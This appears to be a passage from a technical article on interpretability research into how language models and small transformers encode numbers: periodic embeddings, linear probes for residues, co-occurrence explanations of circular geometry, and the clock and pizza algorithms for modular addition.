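Fu and colleagues trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Expressed as a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification at any $T$. At $T = 10$, the transformer's κ was 85.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, stayed at chance.

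The LSTM's embeddings nevertheless had clearly visible peaks at period 10 and its harmonics, with more power there than the transformer's. But their best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Their spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token frequencies, which suggests that the LSTM's number embeddings contain little beyond how common each number is.

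Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. With residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as a transformer does, κ rose to 85 at $T = 2$ and 39 at $T = 10$, and the ratio of the widest to the narrowest within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did nearly as well as the transformer, so reading text one token at a time does not by itself cause the failure.

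The optimizer, which converts a model's errors into changes to its weights, also mattered. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a widely used optimizer, with Muon, a newer one for the weight matrices inside the layers.

| Architecture | κ at $T = 10$ with Muon | κ at $T = 10$ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | chance |

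For each of the three successful architectures, the spectra were nearly the same under both optimizers. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) offers a possible reason for Muon's advantage in two of them. In a small linear model, Muon tends to produce representations that vary more evenly across directions, and a linear probe learns faster from them. The argument doesn't transfer directly to number embeddings, because Fu and colleagues used AdamW for the embedding table even in their Muon runs. Muon could affect the embeddings only through the other layers. The argument also doesn't explain why Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

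The scores for other values of $T$ depend heavily on the probe. The best transformer reached 96.1 at $T = 2$ but only 63.5 at $T = 5$, although a number's residue mod 10 determines its residue mod 5. A linear probe can have trouble getting the residue mod 5 because it must put numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 in the same class, even if the two groups lie far apart. The score for $T = 4$ was 34.9, and those for 3, 7 and 9 were near chance.

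### What the surrounding text contributes

To find out which features of text separate the residues, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with some information removed. In some runs they divided the text into segments containing a limited count of number tokens and blocked attention between segments. In others they cut the text into short windows. They also replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents, which keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection to the words. In the most destructive version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall.

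| Training condition | κ at $T = 10$ |
|---|---|
| Original text, 1,024-token context | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance |

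The spectral peaks remained after all of these changes, including the random redrawing. A model trained on redrawn numbers can still learn how often each number occurs. These models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a number's frequency probably shapes its embedding through the scores the model must give that number when predicting the next token.

Frequency alone is not enough to separate the residues. A model trained with one number per segment can learn only from the words around each number, and it reached 45.0. A model trained with swapped numbers can learn only from other numbers, and it reached 28.8. Neither came close to the result with the full text. The window experiments are harder to interpret because a longer window contains more numbers as well as more words.

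Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. Separable residues may have helped, but the model trained on redrawn numbers had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from text.

### How co-occurrence can produce a circle

These experiments show that context matters, but not how it could arrange words in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived a mechanism and tested it on the months of the year. Their theory applies to methods such as word2vec, which learn word vectors only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. To a good approximation, these methods choose vectors whose dot products match the score

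$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The score is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose, for example, that each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with each neighbouring season and −1 with the opposite one. Four points spaced a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 1 have these dot products, so a method that matches dot products to the scores has to place the seasons on a circle.

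Karkada and colleagues prove in general that if the score for two words depends only on their distance around a cycle, the word vectors consist of sines and cosines of the position on that cycle. If the score also declines smoothly with distance, the longest wave has the largest amplitude, so the main pattern is a single circle. Months in Wikipedia come close to meeting these conditions. The predicted circle matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

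*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to symmetries other than those of a cycle, such as the relations between major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. It also repeats the analysis of months on a smaller Wikipedia sample, where the distance between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their scores.

The months still formed a circle, in the right order, when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about how often months occur near one another. The circle can be recovered from how often each month occurs near other words, many of which vary with the season. For example, "ski" is more common near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order.

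A similar effect could explain why residues became partly separable when each segment contained only one number. If some words tend to occur near numbers with a particular last digit, they would make those numbers' embeddings more similar even if the numbers never appeared in the same segment. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Karkada and colleagues identify such words.

The theory does not yet explain a period of 10 for whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues treat number lines and historical years as open sequences, which don't wrap around. If co-occurrence declines smoothly with distance, the theory predicts an open curve in which slower waves are always stronger than faster ones. A peak at period 10 would require numbers 10 apart to share contexts more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart. Round numbers may well have this property, but pairs such as 13 and 23 would need it too for the symmetry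 to hold.

Tokenization can also create such a pattern directly. In Gemma 2 2B, years with the same last digit had similar activations. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits numbers into digits. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama 3's embeddings, where 735 and 835 are unrelated tokens.

It is unclear from the theory whether a model with enough dimensions would keep a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied a small network that compresses and then reconstructs a list of the words in a passage. The months formed a circle, and related words helped to reconstruct one another. For example, "December" in a passage added evidence for "Christmas". With more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. Tight compression and weight decay, a training penalty on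 large weights, both favour shared structure.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish these circles from those in networks trained on modular addition. Each pair of numbers occurs only once in that training data, so no two numbers are correlated, and the circles must come from the task itself.

### Learning the periods from addition

Training on ordinary addition can also create the periods, but Fu and colleagues found that this depends on the tokenizer. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone, with two runs for each optimizer. With numbers of up to nine digits, or three tokens, all the runs developed sharp peaks at the expected periods, and probes for residues mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

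The reason lies in what each output token requires. With tokens of three digits, 123,456,789 + 987,654,321 breaks into three additions. The last tokens add up to 789 + 321 = 1,110, so the model has to output 110 and carry 1. In general,

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching tokens of the two numbers, $c_i$ is the output token, and the carry $\gamma_i$ is 0 or 1. The model therefore has to learn addition mod 1000, and because 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, the answer also fixes the residues for those periods. Fu and colleagues argue that this shapes the embeddings directly, since the same matrix also produces the output scores.

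A sum that fits in one token has no such requirement. When Fu and colleagues used only numbers whose sum was at most 999, the total never wrapped around, so the training data would have been the same for addition mod 1000 or mod 1111. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the peaks were missing when they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights.

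One of the AdamW runs still learned to solve new single-token sums after about 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training, so a model can add correctly without linearly separable residues in its embeddings.

The number of digits also differed between these experiments, so Fu and colleagues held it fixed in another comparison. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit chunks led to the usual peaks and successful probes, while one that made most of the numbers single tokens led to neither.

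They then changed the base. Training on six-digit sums in base 10 again produced perfect probes for residues mod 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the successful probes were for residues mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Under this kind of training, the periods depend on the base in which the numbers are written.

Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition mod 15 splits into problems mod 3 and mod 5, just as addition mod 10 splits into mod 2 and mod 5. Because $16 = 2^4$ is not a product of smaller coprime numbers, addition mod 16 has no such split. This explanation seems incomplete, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of its terms in any base, so a model could have learned parity in base 16, but this one did not. Tests in other bases, such as 9 and 12, would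 help show whether the split explains the result.

### What this means for earlier findings

Fu and colleagues conclude that a spectrum alone is not good evidence of modular structure, and they name Zhou and colleagues' study among those that inferred the structure from the spectrum. The LSTM supports their conclusion because it has the peaks but not separable residues. The criticism does not apply to studies that decoded held-out numbers, such as those by Levy and Geva and by Kadlčík and colleagues, or to Zhou and colleagues' ablations, which tested how removing frequencies affected the model's answers.

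The earlier conclusion is right for pretrained models, even though the inference behind it was weak. Fu and colleagues ran their linear probe on eight such models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The table gives κ for the single-token numbers in each model's vocabulary. A negative κ means the probe did worse than chance.

| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 3 | Mod 7 | Mod 9 |
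|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
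| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

GPT-2 XL, the model Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, scores above 98 for all three decimal periods. It is smaller than most of the others, so separable residues do not require a very large model.

The scores for 3, 7 and 9 are harder to explain, because a number's last digit gives no information about its residue modulo any of them. These scores tend to rise with model size, but not consistently. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 for residues mod 3, about twice as high as the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. Neither the preference for round numbers nor addition in base 10 would favour these periods, so larger models must pick up some other regularity that these experiments have not isolated.

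Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, in all eight models except DeepSeek-V3. They probed the activation at the last token in a middle layer. Scores were at least 97.7 for residues mod 2, 5 and 10 but stayed at chance for mod 7. The residue mod 7 depends on the whole number, but residues mod 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, which is always in the last token. The probes for 2, 5 and 10 could therefore succeed without any information from the earlier tokens.

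## How do the clock and pizza algorithms add?

A model whose embeddings separate residues still needs a way to combine two numbers. The two best-known proposals, the clock and the pizza, come from small transformers trained only on modular addition, which gives the residue of $a + b$ for a fixed modulus $p$. These transformers are not language models, as their vocabulary contains only the numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ and sometimes an equals sign. They therefore don't show whether pretrained language models add in either way, although Kantamneni and Tegmark later claimed that these models use a form of the clock.

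Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is modular addition, with 12 in place of 0. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The hours are 30 degrees apart on the dial. Both algorithms start by placing the two numbers on a circle like this, but they differ in how they get from those two points to the sum.

### The clock on a 12-hour dial

The clock algorithm adds angles. On the dial, 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

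A network works with the coordinates of the points, not with their angles, and adding the coordinates does not add the angles. Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Here $w$ is the angle between successive numbers, which is 30 degrees on the dial. The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.866) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) lies at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2, the sum of 8 and 6 modulo 12.

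Every term in these identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. The clock therefore needs multiplication, which a purely linear network can't do.

The network must then give each candidate answer $c$ a logit. A third identity supplies one that is highest for the correct answer:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The values $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each candidate answer $c$, so the network can store them as weights, which makes this step linear. For 8 + 6, the logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.866 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the dial.

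### The network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. They called it Fourier multiplication, and the name "clock" came later. The network's input was two numbers and an equals sign, and it produced its answer at the equals sign. It had four attention heads, which work in parallel, and 512 MLP neurons with the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all of the remaining pairs correctly.

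A Fourier transform of the embeddings showed substantial power at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. These key frequencies were $k/113$ for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their periods are not whole numbers; for $k = 14$, the period is 113/14, or about 8.07. Because 113 is prime, each circle has a separate point for each of the 113 numbers, unlike the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in language models, and the order of the numbers differs from circle to circle. Four more training runs from other random starting weights each produced a different set of three or four frequencies, so the task does not seem to favour a particular set.

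Several circles are more reliable than one, as with the number circles in language models. On the circle for $k = 14$, numbers that differ by 8 are only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998 when the correct answer gets 1. The network therefore adds the waves for all its key frequencies, which all peak at the correct answer but tend to differ elsewhere. The table below gives the value of each wave at the correct answer and at three wrong ones, assuming equal weights.

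| $k$ | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

### Evidence that the network uses these waves

Nanda and colleagues began at the output, with the matrix that converts the neurons' activations into logits. It depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the error from ignoring everything else is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. They then measured what the neurons produce along each direction. Along the cosine direction for $k = 14$, it was close to

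$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

which is nearly the first identity multiplied by 44. Across the ten directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ alone explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single key frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in activation, through terms no more complicated than the product of two sines or cosines.

To test whether the network depends on these patterns, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers. The loss would be 4.73 if the network gave all 113 answers the same probability.

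| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the neurons' output | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
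| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Several of these changes lowered the loss, which suggests that what lay outside the waves was mostly noise. But the original loss was already tiny, so the improvements matter little in practice. The last row is more informative, because without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

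Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with different amounts of data, with moduli of 53 and 109, and with a second layer. Every network that learned to add under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The pattern was less clean in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Their embeddings had power at many frequencies, perhaps because dropout encourages redundancy.

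The experiments show what the neurons' output contains more clearly than how the neurons compute it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

This network also showed grokking, meaning that it fit its training examples early but began to solve new ones only much later, and rather suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding angles formed gradually while the network still performed poorly on new pairs, and that performance jumped when weight decay then removed the memorized answers.

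### The pizza on a 12-hour dial

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. To see what happens when attention can't multiply, they fixed the attention weights in one version so that both numbers always counted equally. Attention in this network could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned to add without errors, and its embeddings still formed circles.

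The algorithm they proposed starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Since both points are the same distance from the centre, the line from the centre to their midpoint cuts the angle between them in half. Averaging the coordinates gives

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\\ \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}.$$

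The vector on the right points at half the sum of the two angles. The factor in front of it depends only on the difference between the numbers and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre.

For 8 + 6, the average of (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.433). This point lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 180 and 240, at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 60 degrees, the position of 2.

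When the factor in the formula is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, 180 degrees away from half the summed angle. Doubling the midpoint's angle still gives the summed angle, because the extra 180 degrees become a full turn. All the pairs that add up to 2 on the dial illustrate this.

| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
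| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 0 + 2 | 30° | 0.866 | 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | none |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.866 | 60° |
| 7 + 7 | 210° | 1 | 60° |

The midpoints for a given sum all lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The points closer to that line than to any other form two thin wedges on opposite sides of the centre, like slices of a pizza. To add two numbers, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains their midpoint.

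### How a network doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, because for any angle $t$,

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates $(x, y)$, then $|x| - |y|$ approximates the first coordinate of the doubled point. The same calculation on axes rotated by 45 degrees, $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt2$, approximates the second. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, these formulas give (0.317, 0.612), which lies at about 63 degrees, close enough to 60 to identify the answer as 2.

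ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values, since $|x|$ equals ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$). Trained networks use more neurons than the formula requires and get a better approximation. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one simplified network that used 44 neurons for a single circle.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons in such a group divide the task. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its output points in a direction at twice that angle. The midpoint of 8 and 6, at 210 degrees, mostly activates neurons whose preferred directions are near 210 degrees, and their outputs point to around 420 degrees, or 60. The midpoint of 11 and 3, at 30 degrees, activates neurons on the opposite side, whose outputs also point to around 60 degrees. If the preferred directions are evenly spread around the circle, the errors on either side cancel, and the total points along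 exactly twice the midpoint's angle. (Yip and colleagues describe this sum over neurons as a numerical approximation to an integral.)

Doubling the angle in this way leaves the midpoint's distance from the centre unchanged, apart from a constant factor, so this distance carries over into the logits:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first, which the clock lacks, makes the network less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On the dial, 7 + 7, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all equal 2, but the logit for 2 falls from 1 to 0.866 to 0.5. The logits of the wrong answers shrink in proportion, so 2 still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. Zhong and colleagues use this dependence on $a - b$ in one of their tests to tell the two algorithms apart.

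### When the midpoint falls on the centre

The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the dial. For 8 + 2, the points are at 240 and 60 degrees, and their midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so there is no angle to double, and all the logits are zero. The midpoints for 7 + 1 and 9 + 3 are also at the centre, although the three answers are 10, 8 and 0. The clock algorithm still works for these pairs because it adds the angles. For 8 + 2, it gets 240 + 60 = 300 degrees, the position of 10.

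With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, because half of an odd number isn't a whole number of steps. Modulo 59, the points closest to being opposite are about 177 degrees apart. Their midpoint has a direction, but it is only 0.027 from the centre, so a little noise could change the answer.

Using several circles reduces this problem, because two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The network with fixed attention had three main circles, with frequencies of 3/59, 17/59 and 44/59. For two numbers that differ by 10, such as 4 and 14, the midpoint is 0.027 from the centre on the first circle, 0.93 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the second circle contributes most of the signal for that pair. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly. When they kept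 the six directions in which the embeddings vary most, which contain three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly.

More circles would not be enough with an even modulus. On a 12-hour dial, 8 and 2 are six steps apart. If each step covers an odd multiple of 30 degrees, six steps make an odd number of half turns, so the two points stay opposite. If each step covers an even multiple, the points coincide, but so do the points for 4 and 10, so the circle can't distinguish those two answers.

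Zhong and colleagues also found that each of the main circles had a companion circle on which the angle between successive numbers was twice as large. Doubling the angles puts opposite numbers at the same point. On the dial, 8 moves to 480 degrees, which is the same position as 120 degrees, where 2 lands. Their midpoint is therefore also at 120 degrees, and reversing its direction gives 300 degrees, the position of 10, which is the correct sum. This calculation needs no absolute values.

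On its own, the companion circle would fail for numbers that are close together. For 8 + 8, it also gives 10 instead of 4. But the main circle is most reliable for such pairs, so the two can be combined if the companion has less weight. If the companion has half the weight of the main circle, the combined result for 8 + 8 points toward 4 with length 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the result for 8 + 2 points toward 10 with length 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so both answers are correct even though the modulus is even.

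It is less certain how much trained networks depend on these companions. Zhong and colleagues found that the companions contributed little to the final predictions and got only 16.7% of the sums right by themselves. They suggest that the companions form early in training to compensate for opposite pairs, and that weight decay later makes them less important. Yip and colleagues found a larger role for them. In their networks, which also had fixed attention, about 84% of neurons had a second-strongest frequency that was twice the main one, and its contribution was largest where the pizza's signal was weakest.

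### Which parts of a transformer can multiply

The pizza algorithm is fairly easy for a transformer to implement. Attention with equal weights averages the embeddings, and the MLP computes the absolute values. The clock algorithm's multiplication is harder to implement, but either attention or the MLP can do it.

An attention head multiplies whenever its weights depend on the input, because its output is a set of vectors, each multiplied by a weight. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the weight that each head gave to $a$ was close to 0.5 plus a multiple of a difference between waves, such as $\cos(wa) - \cos(wb)$. The rest of the weight went to $b$. If the head copies the sines of the two numbers with these weights, its output contains the product

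$$(\cos wa - \cos wb)(\sin wa - \sin wb) = \tfrac12\sin 2wa + \tfrac12\sin 2wb - \sin(w(a+b)).$$

The last term is one of the quantities the clock needs. The other two terms each depend on only one of the numbers being added, and the network has to cancel them later.

Only two of the four heads computed such products, one for $k = 35$ and one for $k = 52$. The other two heads, whose weights added up to a constant, amplified the original waves instead. The products for $k$ = 14, 41 and 42 must therefore have come from the MLP, even in the network that provides the main evidence for the clock algorithm.

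An MLP can multiply because the square of a sum contains a product: $(x + y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$. ReLU can be split into a straight line and an absolute value, $(x + |x|)/2$, and the absolute value, like a square, is symmetric around zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) provides evidence that this symmetric part is what matters. The study replaced the ReLU in a trained network with various other functions, and the network still added perfectly with many of them.

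Networks without attention can also add this way. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for periodic weights that let a two-layer network add when its neurons square their inputs. In numerical tests, the same weights also worked with other activation functions, though one needed a very wide network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU when the modulus is an odd prime. In this construction, each neuron receives one wave of $a$ and one of $b$, with independent random starting points. As the number of neurons grows, the chance of a correct answer approaches 100%. Averaging over the starting points also removes any dependence on $a - b$, so an MLP alone can produce the clock's logits.

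Squaring also reveals a close connection between the two algorithms. If the MLP receives the sum of the two embeddings, as in the pizza, and squares its coordinates, the difference between the squares is

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 - (\sin wa + \sin wb)^2 = 2\cos(w(a+b)) + \cos 2wa + \cos 2wb.$$

The last two terms are the sum of the first coordinates on the companion circle. Subtracting them leaves the clock's $\cos(w(a+b))$, with no factor that depends on $a - b$. So a pizza with exact squares and a companion circle would give the same logits as a clock. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that trained networks contain two separate algorithms.

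## Are the clock and the pizza two different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock from the pizza using two measurements, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Later studies found that networks classified as clocks work in much the same way as those classified as pizzas, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that there is only one algorithm.

### Two tests

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to changes in the two numbers' embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. If $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for the answer $c$ given $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the embeddings, the measure is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

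$$s_g = \operatorname*{mean}_{a,b,c}\;\frac{\nabla_{\mathbf{E}_a} Q_{abc}\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{E}_b} Q_{abc}}{\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{E}_a} Q_{abc}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{E}_b} Q_{abc}\rVert}.$$

In the pizza, the logits depend only on the average of the two embeddings, so the gradients with respect to each embedding are identical and $s_g$ is 1. In the clock, the coordinates multiply each other, so the effect of moving one number depends on where the other is. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour dial, the logit for 2 rises fastest when the point for 8 moves in the 240-degree direction or the point for 6 moves in the 180-degree direction. These directions are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. In general, the clock's cosine similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs.

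Distance irrelevance measures how far the logit of the correct answer, $L_{ab}$, varies for reasons other than the difference between the two numbers:

$$q = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_d\,\operatorname{std}(L_{ab} \text{ for pairs with } a-b=d)}{\operatorname{std}(L_{ab} \text{ for all pairs})}.$$

In the pizza, pairs with the same difference $a-b$ have the same logit for the correct answer, so $q$ is 0. For example, 8 + 6 and 3 + 1 both get 0.866 on the dial. A perfect clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to measure. In a trained clock the logits vary, but the variation depends little on $a-b$, so $q$ is high.

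| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Network with fixed attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Network with learned attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ideal clock | 0 | high |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced each network's embeddings to a single circle. The network with fixed attention then failed completely for certain differences between the numbers, while the accuracy of the network with learned attention didn't depend on the difference. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the clock's explained 75%.

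These results are less independent than they look, because both arise largely from combining the two embeddings symmetrically. With fixed attention, the MLP receives the embeddings almost entirely as a sum, so the gradients would match regardless of what the MLP computes. The logits depend on $a-b$ because, as Zhong and colleagues prove, any symmetric linear combination of the two numbers' sines and cosines contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. They therefore define the pizza by this pattern in the logits, not by the circuit that produces it.

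### From fixed to learned attention

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention partway between fixed and learned. They replaced each head's attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. The attention rate $\alpha$ is 0 for fixed attention and 1 for fully learned attention.

One-layer transformers of width 128 had scores typical of the pizza at low attention rates and of the clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

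Some networks fell between the two groups. Zhong and colleagues propose that these networks are hybrids that use some circles for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm.

The comparison covers only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. So the clock and the pizza are not the only possibilities, even for this simple task.

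### The integral inside the pizza

The sum over neurons that doubles the angle in a pizza approximates an integral, as Yip and colleagues showed. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$, which sets the midpoint direction it responds to most, and it contributes to the logit of each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc+2\phi)$. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, their total would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

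The half-angle on the left becomes the full angle on the right. The midpoint's distance from the centre multiplies the whole expression and is the same for every neuron.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it computes a weighted sum instead. This is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the function's value at that neuron's phase and whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, with 512 neurons and four key frequencies, the phases for one frequency were about 3 degrees apart on average. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes the same doubling in two-layer networks and compares the sum to a majority vote, in which the biases of individual neurons cancel.

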